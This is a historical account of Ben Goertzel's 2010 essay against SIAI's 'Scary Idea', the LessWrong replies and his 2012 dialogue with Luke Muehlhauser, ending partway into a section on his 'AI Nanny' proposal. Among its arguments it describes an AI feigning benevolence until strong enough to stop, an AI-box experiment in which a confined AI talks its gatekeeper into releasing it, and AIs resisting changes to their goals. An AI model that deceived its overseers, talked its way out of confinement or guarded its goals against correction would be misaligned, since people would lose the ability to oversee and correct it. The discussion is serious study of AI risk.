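# Ben Goertzel's 2010 essay against the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", and the replies to it

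## Goertzel, the Singularity Institute and the argument he called the Scary Idea

On 29 October 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published a blog post called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. For years he had heard people around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), claim that building advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. Goertzel disputed that claim. Separately, he complained that nobody had laid out a clear logical argument for it, though he had at least skimmed everything on the subject by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher.

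The dispute concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to reason and act across most domains, as a person can. Goertzel was trying to build one, so the claim he was contesting, if true, meant that his own work threatened everyone alive. He and Cassio Pennachin had edited a 2007 book titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, and he had organised the field's annual research conference since 2006, as he recalls in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025).

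### The institute and its director of research

By 2010 SIAI's main concern was that advanced AI could go wrong, but the institute had not always been so worried. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a September 2008 post, Yudkowsky recalled once accepting that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity while still thinking that the Singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, could not go wrong. He had believed that if people survived long enough to reach it, it would be too smart to be corrupted. Even after he began considering an AI's goals, he wrote, he did not emotionally believe that failure was possible.

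*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) is SIAI's own short account of itself. It starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then see further improvements to make, and would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. SIAI worked to make the consequences of such an explosion good through research, education and conferences, including the annual Singularity Summits. Its main approach was to promote what it called Friendly AI, meaning AI "with benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement".

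Each half of that definition set a research problem. One was to keep an AI's goals stable as it changed its own code. Yudkowsky and colleagues offered a thought experiment in which Gandhi, who does not want to kill people, refuses a pill that would make him want to. With most goal systems, an AI should protect its goals in the same way, provided it can correctly foresee what a change to its code will do. But a self-improving AI might make a million such changes, and every one would have to avoid catastrophic effects. The other problem was to choose the right goals. They thought human values far too complicated to write down as a list of rules, and suggested that an AI might have to learn them by observing people, asking questions or scanning brains.

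They also argued that one might prove what an AI is trying to do without proving what will happen when it tries. Nobody can tell by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it will beat Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones.

Goertzel attributed SIAI's lack of practical AGI work to its beliefs. He wrote that anyone who fully accepts the Scary Idea should neither build AGI systems nor publish theory on how to build them, and should look for a design that they can prove good in advance. Yudkowsky and colleagues did not frame this as a prohibition, but the work they proposed was theoretical, such as extending mathematical models of programs that rewrite themselves while keeping their goals.

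Goertzel had been involved with the institute before he wrote the essay. In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind, Goertzel's AI company in New York, to persuade its staff to slow down and think about safety. While there, he also showed Goertzel a programming language he was designing for creating AGI. In 2001 Goertzel endorsed the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI*, its first long treatment of AI safety. In 2008 SIAI and Novamente, a later Goertzel company, provided the seed money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. The institute's share paid a couple of programmers to extract code from Novamente's proprietary system.

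While that funding lasted, Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at SIAI, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. Relations cooled after Tyler Emerson handed leadership of the institute to Michael Vassar, SIAI decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus, and Goertzel gave up the title. He was still an adviser to SIAI when he wrote the essay, in which he praised its Summits. In 2025 he said he had been head of research in the early 2000s, but in his 2010 account he tied the post to the OpenCog funding. The 2010 account is probably more reliable because he wrote it soon after the events.

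Goertzel's appointment was odd because Yudkowsky had written in January 2005 that if Novamente's system ever crossed the finish line, "we all die". In 2010, readers of LessWrong, the community blog that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, asked him how SIAI could have made Goertzel its research director after that. He replied that he and Goertzel were each convinced the other was "mostly harmless".

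### The comments that prompted the essay

Earlier in October 2010, Goertzel had posted an appeal for money, *What would it take to move rapidly*. He estimated that a team of 33 people would cost about $5 million a year, and bet that five years of funding, $25 million in all, would produce an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the general intelligence of a small child. He could then teach, study and build on that system.

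An anonymous reader replied that he was glad the funding was missing, because the Friendly AI problem remained unsolved and Goertzel's work would only bring the end of the world closer. An anonymous commenter also told him that the first AGI had to be exactly right or "the future is lost". Goertzel called this paranoid and asked for a link to a solid argument. He received one link to a post by Yudkowsky on the fragility of human value and two to LessWrong wiki pages, and replied that he found a conclusion there but no argument.

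The most notorious comment came from a reader with the username nick012000. He or she argued that if Goertzel were 99.9 per cent sure his AI was safe, the remaining 0.1 per cent chance of killing six billion people would amount to six million expected deaths, making it the moral equivalent of the Holocaust to go ahead. The commenter later wrote that anyone who proceeds without being 100 per cent sure is "committing the Holocaust". An OpenCog developer replied that about 50 million people die every year anyway, so by the same calculation an AI able to prevent even half of those deaths would save more lives than it was expected to take.

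Goertzel quoted the Holocaust line in his essay as an example of where SIAI's thinking led, while noting that its author probably had no direct connection with the institute. It is a poor example of the Scary Idea because the calculation assumes only a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and would hold even for someone who thought AGI almost certainly safe. Goertzel had noticed this difference in the comment thread. He wrote that people began by telling him catastrophe was nearly certain, but when he pressed them for the argument, they said only that he could not be sure it wouldn't happen.

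After the thread, several people emailed Goertzel to ask for a proper statement of his views on SIAI, and he wrote the essay in response.

### What the Scary Idea asserts

Goertzel said he worded the idea carefully to avoid annoying too many people. The idea was that continuing toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", or something close to it such as Friendly AI, "is highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He added that people who believed this rarely explained what they meant by "provably". Any proof about a real machine rests on assumptions about the world, and he guessed that they meant a proof whose assumptions some responsible party finds reasonable.

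Goertzel agreed that AGI carried significant risks and could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. He thought the same of nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrower kinds of AI. He objected to the step from "could" to "highly likely", and fifteen years later he still described that distinction as the main idea of the post. He counted the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among those who knew SIAI's thinking well and did not take that step either.

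Goertzel's wording fairly reports what Yudkowsky, the institute's leading thinker, believed, but it overstates what the institute had endorsed in its 2010 overview. In that paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that a broad range of designs might look safe at first yet "could cause human extinction" if developed as far as an intelligence explosion. They also said they were not trying to predict whether things would go well or badly. Yudkowsky went further when writing on his own, as the remark about Novamente shows.

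### The four premises

Since he could find no written argument, Goertzel assembled one from things he had read and heard. It has four premises, here slightly compressed:

1. A mind picked at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human-like values may not be good enough, and will probably diverge fast into something with little regard for them.
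3. Once AGI passes some threshold of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it.
4. A hard takeoff from any design that is not provably Friendly will very probably end in an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel stressed that the wording was his own. Each premise has a recognisable source in SIAI's writings, though in places he changed what he took from them.

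The first comes from Yudkowsky's idea of mind space, the set of all possible minds, of which human minds are a small part. LessWrong's *Mind design space* explains that people can safely assume, for instance, that a stranger feels anger and sadness and speaks a language. Those traits are products of human evolution, and a machine need not share them. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) warned that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. In support, he noted that there are roughly two to the trillionth power minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify, so a statement about all of them has that many chances to be false, and a statement that some mind of a given kind exists has as many chances to be true.

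This is an argument against generalising about AIs, including by assuming that any intelligent being will turn out kind. It does not estimate how many minds are friendly. Goertzel's premise is about odds, which depend on how likely each mind is to come up, and a count of minds does not establish that.

The second premise comes from *Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 post by Yudkowsky that the anonymous commenter had sent to Goertzel. Yudkowsky argues there that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail. Complexity here means that a few simple rules cannot sum up what people care about. Fragility means that losing even a small part of the full set of rules could ruin the result. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which does not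 reach a person 90 per cent similar to your friend.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values but no distaste for repetition would find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. He argued that an intelligent mind could learn without this distaste, because an efficient learner explores only as much as is useful, then settles on the best option it has found and repeats it. In his view, evolution happened to give humans a wish for novelty for its own sake. He claimed that more than one such omission could be fatal, not that every one would be. The best evidence for Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument is Yudkowsky's admission that the full defence of the thesis was scattered through about three quarters of his posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and that he might summarise it "some other week".

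The premise and the post differ in two ways. First, Yudkowsky was writing about a future without worth, which could still have people in it. To link such a future to human extinction, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that human survival takes energy and matter, and that an AI indifferent to people may have other uses for both. Second, Goertzel wrote of values that start out nearly right and then diverge, whereas the post is about something missing from the start. By the reasoning of the Gandhi example, an AI that could foresee the effects of changing itself would keep its faulty values and pursue them ever more capably.

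The third premise concerns hard takeoff, a rapid rise from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence through self-improvement, which Yudkowsky nicknamed "FOOM". He had defended the idea in a 2008 debate with Hanson, and *What I Think, If Not Why*, his list of positions from that debate, used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades. In the 2010 overview, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that every improvement makes an AI better at finding the next one, but that the easiest improvements come first, so returns may fall. They expected the first effect to be strong. They added that if software is the bottleneck, by the time someone writes the right program there may be a glut of cheap hardware on which to run many fast copies of it. They also thought humans were probably near the bottom of the range of minds able to sustain a technological civilisation, with much room above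 them. They conceded that the rate was hard to estimate and concluded that the explosion "may be sudden", a weaker claim than Goertzel's "fairly likely".

The fourth premise draws chiefly on *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a draft chapter that Oxford University Press published in 2008. Yudkowsky began it by writing that the greatest danger of AI is "that people conclude too early that they understand it". He divided mistakes in setting an AI's goals into philosophical failure, where the builders aim at the wrong thing, and technical failure, where the machine does not do what they meant. His example of technical failure was a proposal to train machines to recognise happiness in human faces and voices and then give them the goal of producing it. A weak machine of this kind might please people, but a very powerful one might instead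 fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces because that would be easier. Yudkowsky therefore wanted designers to assume that their AI would have absolute power, and to treat a design as already broken if it would hurt people under that assumption.

Yudkowsky and colleagues added that testing might not catch the fault, because an unsafe AI could imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop pretending. In the list of positions from the Hanson debate, Yudkowsky went further and described the bad outcome as the default. In his scenario, researchers with shallow insight build a system that improves itself haphazardly. Its values shift as it improves, then become fixed once it is competent enough to preserve them.

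The third and fourth premises together yield the conclusion, and the first two are reasons for believing the fourth. If most possible minds are unfriendly, and a mind with nearly human values is as bad as one with very different values, then builders who merely aim at a friendly AI are little more likely to succeed than builders who pick a mind at random. Without the second premise the first would hardly matter, because nobody proposes to pick a mind at random.

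The chance of extinction from an unproven AGI is at least the chance of a hard takeoff multiplied by the chance that one causes extinction. If "fairly likely" means 70 per cent and "very probably" means 90, figures chosen only for illustration, the product is 63 per cent, which is alarming but falls short of "highly likely". Reaching "highly likely" would require a route to disaster without a hard takeoff. Goertzel's list includes no such route, although the anonymous commenter had suggested to him that an AI that grows slowly could also behave well until it is able to wipe people out.

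Goertzel conceded that the argument "makes sense, if you accept the premises". He found the first premise reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the other three.

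## Goertzel's objections and the first replies, 2010

By the morning after Goertzel posted his essay, LessWrong readers were arguing about it in a long thread on the site. Some defended SIAI, some sided with Goertzel, and a few thought both were claiming more than they knew.

### Possible is not likely

Goertzel expected people to ask what would follow if the Scary Idea were true, even though nobody had shown that it was. He answered that showing that a disaster is possible is very different from having an argument that it is likely.

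The gap is easy to underestimate when a conclusion depends on several steps, because each step can be likely while the conclusion is only slightly more likely than not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disaster requires a hard takeoff, a failure to stop it, and a resulting AGI that disregards human life, and that each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. For an overall chance of 95 per cent, each step would need a chance of about 98 per cent.

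The 51 per cent covers only one route to disaster, and others would raise the total. If a second route had a 50 per cent chance of causing disaster when the first did not, the total would be about 76 per cent. In a comment earlier in 2010 on *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a post by the LessWrong user XiXiDu, Yudkowsky likewise called a hard takeoff the conclusion of many "disjunctive lines of reasoning", meaning that any one of them would be enough to support it.

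The main reply on LessWrong was that people should act on expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, rather than on likelihood alone. One reader scored continued AI development at +1 if it went well and −1,000,000 if it ended humanity, and scored stopping development to work on safety theory at 0. With a 1 per cent chance of extinction, the expected value of continuing is about −9,999. Even for a person who thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that this calculation is right, and no danger otherwise, it is about −99.

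Some readers likened the calculation to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. A defender replied that 1 per cent is not tiny, but agreed that the other 99 per cent should not all count as "everything goes fine".

The zero assigned to stopping is a bigger problem. Goertzel thought that delay would do great harm, since people die every day of diseases that AGI might cure, and AGI might be the best protection against other dangerous technologies. He turned the Holocaust remark around, saying that anyone who avoided building beneficial AGI out of speculative fear was "killing my grandma". Delay may also let a less careful team finish first. But a commenter pointed out that building AGI now is not justified merely because it would save more lives than it would take, if further safety work could improve the odds.

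Another reader warned against treating ignorance as grounds for alarm, and took an example from climate economics. Martin Weitzman had shown that uncertainty about which probability distribution is correct can give extreme outcomes so much weight that the expected cost of a catastrophe is infinite. Jim Manzi objected that, by this reasoning, people who knew nothing should spend all their money on the risk they understood least. The best response in the thread, which did not rely on this uncertainty, was that small chances of extinction matter greatly to anyone who gives full weight to future generations, but that the risk from AI must still be weighed against every other threat to them.

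An expected-value argument can therefore justify safety research, and perhaps delay, but it does not show that extinction is "highly likely", the claim Goertzel had rejected. One critic who had accused him of ignoring expected value withdrew the accusation after reading the whole essay, and concluded that Goertzel had been responding to SIAI supporters who ignored it themselves.

### Whether intelligence brings empathy

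Goertzel doubted the first premise because he thought intelligence and empathy might be linked. A mind with enough real-world intelligence might tend to feel connected to the universe and so be reluctant to crush other sentient beings. He was no more certain of this than of its opposite. One LessWrong reader replied that the space of possible minds obviously contains every combination of intelligence and empathy. But Goertzel was talking about a tendency, and another reader observed that some combinations may be much less probable than others.

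The thread's longest exchange began when a reader went further than Goertzel and argued that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy. He said an AGI that destroyed humanity for a quick gain would lose the benefits of cooperation, which could continue forever. An opponent asked how much empathy he had for an E. coli bacterium. He said he had none, because he and a bacterium could not cooperate to their mutual benefit. The opponent replied that a superintelligence might find people just as useless, and could make more of them if it needed them.

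A third reader raised comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. In an invented example, a machine can make 100 designs or 100 bricks in an hour, and a person can make one design or ten bricks. The machine gives up one design for each brick it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design. If the person makes ten bricks and trades them to the machine for five designs, the machine gives up five designs instead of ten, and the person gets five designs instead of one.

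The thread credits a reader named Nesov with the reply that this compares trading with people only to ignoring them, when a powerful AI could also turn them into something else. If the matter and energy that sustain the person could run extra machinery making 50 designs an hour, the AI would gain ten times as much by converting its trading partner as by trading. Human firms do not have this option, so economists can usually leave it out. Another reader added that dealing with slow-thinking humans might take a superintelligence more effort than the trade was worth.

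This means that comparative advantage can't guarantee safety. It also shows a weakness in the argument from cooperation, since an AI that treats people well only because it benefits has no reason to continue once the benefit ends. But Goertzel had never claimed that safety was guaranteed. He had said that nobody understood how intelligence and empathy were related, and nobody in the thread explained it.

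### Whether human value is fragile

Goertzel disputed the second premise, arguing that human value has changed throughout history, already takes many forms, and will probably keep changing alongside AGI. He concluded that human value was "fairly robust".

One reader thought that this missed the danger. He or she argued that it was hard to put something like human values into a machine in the first place, and that most AGI programmers underestimated how complicated those values were and settled for "hacky" solutions. Goertzel agreed with much of this elsewhere in his essay. He called human value nebulous, fuzzy and ever-shifting, and said that people grasp it largely through experience and empathy, not through statements they could write down. He used this to argue against proofs of safety, but it is also a reason to expect mistakes.

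Another critic argued that values have changed since Victorian times, but over generations, whereas an AGI with a microchip factory might change the world in weeks. This reader compared human values to a mountain, which is robust to weather "but not robust to falling into the sun".

Historical change is evidence that human societies can survive shifts in their values. It is weak evidence about a machine that never had those values, because every society in the historical record consisted of people with much the same evolved emotions. The objection therefore answers Goertzel's own wording of the premise, in which nearly human values "rapidly diverge", but largely does not address Yudkowsky's claim about values with a piece missing. Yudkowsky could still be wrong. One of Goertzel's supporters complained that nobody had shown the core of Friendliness to be complex, and noted that a very simple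 formula generates the endlessly intricate Mandelbrot set. It was fair to ask for that evidence, though the supporter did not offer a simple formula for ethics.

### Learning from early systems

Goertzel accepted that a hard takeoff could happen but did not know how to estimate the odds. He thought it very unlikely before an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual.

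People would then have time to learn. Goertzel proposed building early systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot maids, and studying their ethics as well as their thinking. Researchers would use those experiments to develop a theory of AGI, and humanity would then decide what to do next. It might build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to keep dangerous technologies under control.

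A gradual approach does not guarantee a gradual takeoff. One critic pointed out that the path to nuclear fission took years, but the reaction itself was fast. In the comments on XiXiDu's follow-up post, *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010), a reader suggested that the hard part of AGI might come before the first working prototype and that progress would be much easier afterwards. Others replied that first prototypes usually accomplish little, and that decades of improvement often follow before a technology matters. A supporter of fast takeoff answered that aeroplanes, unlike AGI, cannot design their own successors.

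The most direct reply to Goertzel's programme concerned testing. Programmers normally find mistakes by running their code, but if running a program might set off a takeoff, they might have no chance to correct the mistakes afterward. SIAI's defenders agreed that developers could safely test separate components, but objected to switching on the complete system, even in a test environment, before someone had shown by other means that it was Friendly. Developers also could not count on the AI to correct itself, because an AI with mistaken goals would have no reason to change them.

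One sceptic thought it a fallacy to suppose that people could build an intelligent machine but not a test harness to restrain it. Defenders of SIAI often cited Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, in which a person playing a confined AI tries to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. The sceptic answered that nobody sensible would let one person talk to the AI while also having sole power to release it. He added that while one team searched for a proof, another might finish a working machine, and the first team's standards would no longer matter. A supporter of caution argued instead that if several AIs were improving themselves at once, the least careful would win, so it would be safer for one project to work slowly and in secret.

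One reader proposed, as a compromise, letting an AI design improved versions of itself but never run them. He suggested that confined systems somewhat smarter than any human could then design a Friendly AI and prove it safe, and people would check the proof. When asked how he would limit the systems' intelligence, he said he would keep his own AIs from modifying themselves until he had a proven design. He also doubted that even an AI free to modify itself could begin runaway self-improvement before its intelligence was well above the human maximum.

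Much of this dispute depends on where the threshold for takeoff lies. If Goertzel was right about it, an artificial toddler is far from takeoff and researchers can test it safely, so the objection to test runs applies only to later machines. His critics did not show that a toddler could take off. They had a better case against relying on what researchers would learn from testing it, because a system that behaves well while weak may not do so once it is strong. Experiments could still reveal a great deal about how such systems fail, which theory alone was unlikely to do.

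Goertzel worried more about "nasty people" who might misuse early AGIs or hurriedly build a superhuman one. Some readers saw little difference between this worry and the Scary Idea, since somebody reckless is always likely to go ahead. Another reader contrasted the fear that someone will use nuclear weapons with the fear that a nuclear reaction will ignite the atmosphere. Governments can try to control who has the weapons, but nobody can be allowed to start such a reaction. Goertzel's plan assumes that AGI resembles the weapons, at least in its early stages.

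### Proof, GOLEM and the choice of goals

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. Mathematical proofs about computation apply to ideal computers, he argued, but real computers are physical objects, and a revision of physics might make the proof irrelevant. Nor could a proof rule out that aliens were waiting to eat humanity once it reached an IQ of 333, which he considered hardly more outlandish than the Scary Idea. And even if someone proved that a machine would always pursue a certain goal, nobody knew how to define "safety" or "Friendliness" precisely enough to use as that goal.

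Goertzel also asked whether a designer could prove in advance, given reasonable assumptions about physics and the environment, that an AGI would never stray far from its original goal. He thought his own theoretical design, GOLEM, might offer a way to do this, and that it came closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything SIAI had published. But GOLEM needed far too much computing power to be practical, and he strongly suspected that a mind with realistic computing resources would be somewhat unpredictable. He cited neuroscience, his practical design work and his theoretical work on GOLEM in support, but did not set out the argument, much the same omission he had complained of in SIAI's case.

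Several readers thought Goertzel had misunderstood what SIAI wanted to prove. In their view, the proof only had to show that an AI would keep its values when it modified itself, not that nothing bad could ever happen. This answers his objection about aliens, which applies equally to his own plan, and weakens his objection from physics. It doesn't address the difficulty of stating the goal, because a proof that an AI will keep its values is reassuring only if those values are good.

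Yudkowsky proposed to get round that difficulty with Coherent Extrapolated Volition. An AI's designers would have it work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, and act on the wishes they would share, instead of giving it a finished list of values. Goertzel called this "incredibly infeasible", though a great science-fiction idea. He preferred Coherent Aggregated Volition, which would combine the values people actually hold, but he admitted that it was neither guaranteed to work nor neatly formalised. Bill Hibbard's *SIAI CV critique* identified another gap in Yudkowsky's plan. If the AI could not find a reliable common volition, it was supposed to refrain from creating superintelligent minds, but that would not stop anyone else from creating them by other methods.

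One critic thought that if proof is out of reach, Goertzel should conclude that nobody ought to build AGI, and suspected him of justifying his own work. Another reader saw nothing wrong with pursuing a plan that had only a chance of turning out well. The reply was that the target is so small that "anything but a proof" leaves almost no chance of hitting it. This repeats the fourth premise, so it could not persuade someone who had already rejected that premise.

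A more moderate commenter agreed that a complete proof was infeasible, since a proof would be as likely to contain errors as the program itself, but wanted researchers to move in that direction instead of publishing everything and taking no precautions. Goertzel later took a position close to this. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) still thought a guarantee was probably impossible, but they saw options other than holding back AGI or plunging ahead recklessly.

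### The search for a single document

Goertzel had promised to revise his essay if anyone sent him a link to a clear argument for the Scary Idea. A LessWrong reader pointed out that SIAI's supporters could refute his complaint by posting such a link, and that if they couldn't, the institute should make writing the argument a priority.

Of the texts people suggested, Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk came closest to the argument Goertzel had asked for, but a reader who looked through its 44 pages found little resembling it. The next suggestion was *What I Think, If Not Why*, and the person who suggested it noted that, as the title indicates, it gives views without the reasons for them. Someone else recommended a two-page conference paper by Kaj Sotala as a summary of SIAI's position, but Sotala explained in the discussion that it dealt with how an AGI might become more powerful than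 humanity, which is only the third premise. Other readers posted lists of links, and one recipient said he had read nearly all of them and found them about as consistent as the Bible.

On 31 October the sceptic who had been following these offers concluded that no such document existed. A reader sympathetic to SIAI found Goertzel's complaint odd, because Goertzel's reconstruction of the argument matched what the reader had been seeing on LessWrong. Both could be right, because regular readers' ability to recognise the argument did not help an outsider who wanted to check it.

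XiXiDu had already tried to check the institute's claims. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* he asked for the data behind its estimates and compared its reasoning to "a castle in the air". Yudkowsky told him to read his debate with Hanson and asked whether he had better data from elsewhere. At the time, the debate was spread over a series of blog posts, which MIRI (2013) later collected as a book.

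On 1 November 2010, three days after Goertzel's essay, XiXiDu described in *What I would like the SIAI to publish* a paper that would satisfy him. In it, SIAI, or anyone convinced of the Scary Idea, should state "concisely and mathematically" how they had come to make Friendly AI their top priority, giving their probabilities and the reasoning behind them. The paper should compare AI with other threats to human survival and consider the downsides of slowing research. It should estimate how likely gradual development was compared with an intelligence explosion, and address whether a superhuman mind would be dangerous without something like advanced nanotechnology. It should also explain why there was no visible trace of runaway AIs built by other civilisations.

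One commenter replied that no data existed, so SIAI could offer only rough guesses, which would give its opponents something to attack. XiXiDu answered that he wanted formulas into which people could put their own estimates, not probabilities that would survive peer review. That request was reasonable even if every estimate was a guess, because the formulas would at least show which assumptions the conclusion depended on and where two people disagreed.

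Goertzel joined this discussion under his own name. He supported the exercise and predicted that it would produce a very broad range of probabilities. He thought it would show neither that AGI without a provably Friendly design was almost certain to end badly nor that it was almost certain to be safe. Someone replied that a more useful question was whether success with his "artificial toddler" would raise or lower the chance of a good long-term future. Broad uncertainty does not settle that question, and Goertzel needed an answer as much as SIAI did.

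### Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil

Goertzel had said that Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil rejected the Scary Idea. The evidence for this is weakest for Kurzweil. Goertzel mentioned that Kurzweil was an adviser to SIAI, which suggests that Kurzweil knew its ideas, but the essay cites nothing he said about this one.

When LessWrong readers asked for a reference for Bostrom, someone cited his paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Another reader objected that it only urged caution, as Goertzel did. A commenter on XiXiDu's post recalled that Bostrom put the chance of AI by 2100 near 50 per cent and, if it arrived by then, the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 20 per cent. Those figures imply a risk of around 10 per cent this century. They support Goertzel, since 20 per cent is not "highly likely", but they are one person's recollection. They also cover AI in general,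 including AI built with good safeguards, whereas the Scary Idea concerns AI built without them.

Hanson replied in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. He doubted that an unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month, and thought it even less likely that a provably Friendly design would restrain such a machine. Goertzel was therefore right that Hanson rejected the Scary Idea. But Hanson expected economic growth to speed up suddenly, with machines doing most of the thinking, and he thought competition would inevitably produce creatures whose values people today would dislike. In that sense, he wrote, he saw "a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI as likely". He considered it acceptable, if not ideal, for humanity's descendants to have different values, and thought that trying to prevent this through a world government would be more dangerous.

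## The 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser and the attempt to write the argument down

Fourteen months after the essay, nobody at SIAI had sent Goertzel the argument he had asked for. Michael Anissimov, a long-time staff member, had promised him a systematic write-up but had not produced one. In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined the institute the previous September and was now its executive director, began a written exchange with Goertzel for publication. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) runs from January to March, and *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) from April to May.

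Goertzel and Muehlhauser both thought that AGI would probably arrive this century, that it would transform the world and might end humanity, and that a good outcome would take careful effort.

Muehlhauser suspected that he and Goertzel disagreed about the basics of how to reason. He wanted people and machines to approximate the laws of logic, probability theory and decision theory as closely as they could. Goertzel replied that the theorems justifying probability theory assume unlimited computing power, so nobody had shown that explicit probabilistic reasoning is best for a mind with limited resources. Muehlhauser answered that a finite mind can still approximate an ideal. They then dropped the subject and turned to AGI.

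### What the institute had put in writing

In March Goertzel confirmed that the 2010 essay still reflected his basic opinion. He would accept a non-mathematical argument for the Scary Idea if it was as careful as the one in the philosopher David Chalmers's paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", which he called somewhat dull but precise. He suspected that anyone who tried to write such an argument would find huge holes in it.

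Muehlhauser said he had the same complaint, and wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written Chalmers's paper ten years earlier. Since joining SIAI he had co-written two papers on the basics. "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" argues that human values are complex and hard to specify. He had written the other, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", with Anna Salamon of SIAI, and he asked Goertzel which of its claims he rejected.

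Goertzel rejected very little of the paper. Its three core claims are that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that if it arrives, there is a good chance an intelligence explosion will lead to vastly superhuman AI, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously. Goertzel called this "plain vanilla Singularitarianism". He thought the word "could" made the last claim almost obvious, and he noted that the paper never argued that AGI without a proof of Friendliness would probably kill everyone. Muehlhauser agreed that it covered only the basics. He had written it to open a book about the intelligence explosion, not about SIAI's ideas, and he wanted to make clear first that the institute's case did not depend on Kurzweil's curves of accelerating change.

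### The random mind

SIAI's people made the stronger claim in conversation. In 2010 Salamon gave a guest lecture in a class on the Singularity that Goertzel and his father taught at Rutgers University. As Goertzel remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless its makers had carefully based it on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random from mind space has effectively no chance of being friendly to humans.

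Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build an AGI with goals that looked friendly and a roughly human-like architecture, though it would be more inclined than a person to act rationally on its goals. People would then raise it carefully and bring it into society. He wrote that Salamon fell back on saying that the risk was not zero and, with such high stakes, it was better to be safe than sorry. He reported having much the same argument with Anissimov, Yudkowsky, Vassar and Emerson over the years. This account is Goertzel's own memory, and Muehlhauser sympathised only if it was accurate. However, the comments that prompted the 2010 essay had followed the same course.

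Goertzel was right that the size of mind space does not by itself determine how dangerous AI would be. A good darts player can hit a bullseye even though it covers a tiny part of the wall. The danger depends on how well the builders can aim and how far they can miss without disaster. Salamon's argument, as Goertzel reported it, addressed neither point. But Goertzel's answer shows only that builders would be aiming, not that they would aim well.

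### Three demands and a concession

Goertzel asked SIAI to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or call it a common intuition and admit that no rigorous argument existed. He wrote that he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity, but not because other people had a feeling about it.

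Muehlhauser answered the same day. He planned to formalise the arguments for whatever he ended up believing, then write them up clearly. In the meantime, he said publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, "at least, not to my satisfaction". Goertzel thanked him for a "genuinely rational response".

Muehlhauser thus agreed with Goertzel that, as of March 2012, nobody had properly written the argument down. Goertzel had also wanted SIAI to call the idea an intuition, but Muehlhauser called it a view and conceded only that the published case for it was inadequate. People can hold a view for good reasons that they have never collected in one place. Muehlhauser also promised to defend whatever he ended up believing, which left open the possibility that he might abandon the Scary Idea while trying to write it down.

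Some LessWrong readers thought the argument short enough for a comment. One gave it in four steps that were similar to the premises Goertzel had assembled in 2010, but stressed that an AI's goals would become fixed during a hard takeoff. Another objected that every step after the takeoff lacked strong technical support. A commenter then reasoned that if Goertzel thought imprecise goals were good enough, he would have to believe either that goals that start close to human values move toward them before becoming fixed, or that a large region of possible goals would be acceptable. Goertzel's hopes for a careful upbringing seem to depend on the first possibility, and neither side had evidence for or against it.

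### The AI Nanny

Goertzel had two quibbles with "Evidence and Import". He rejected its use of work by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro on the drives that advanced AIs would tend to have, and he thought it dismissed his "AI Nanny" proposal too quickly.

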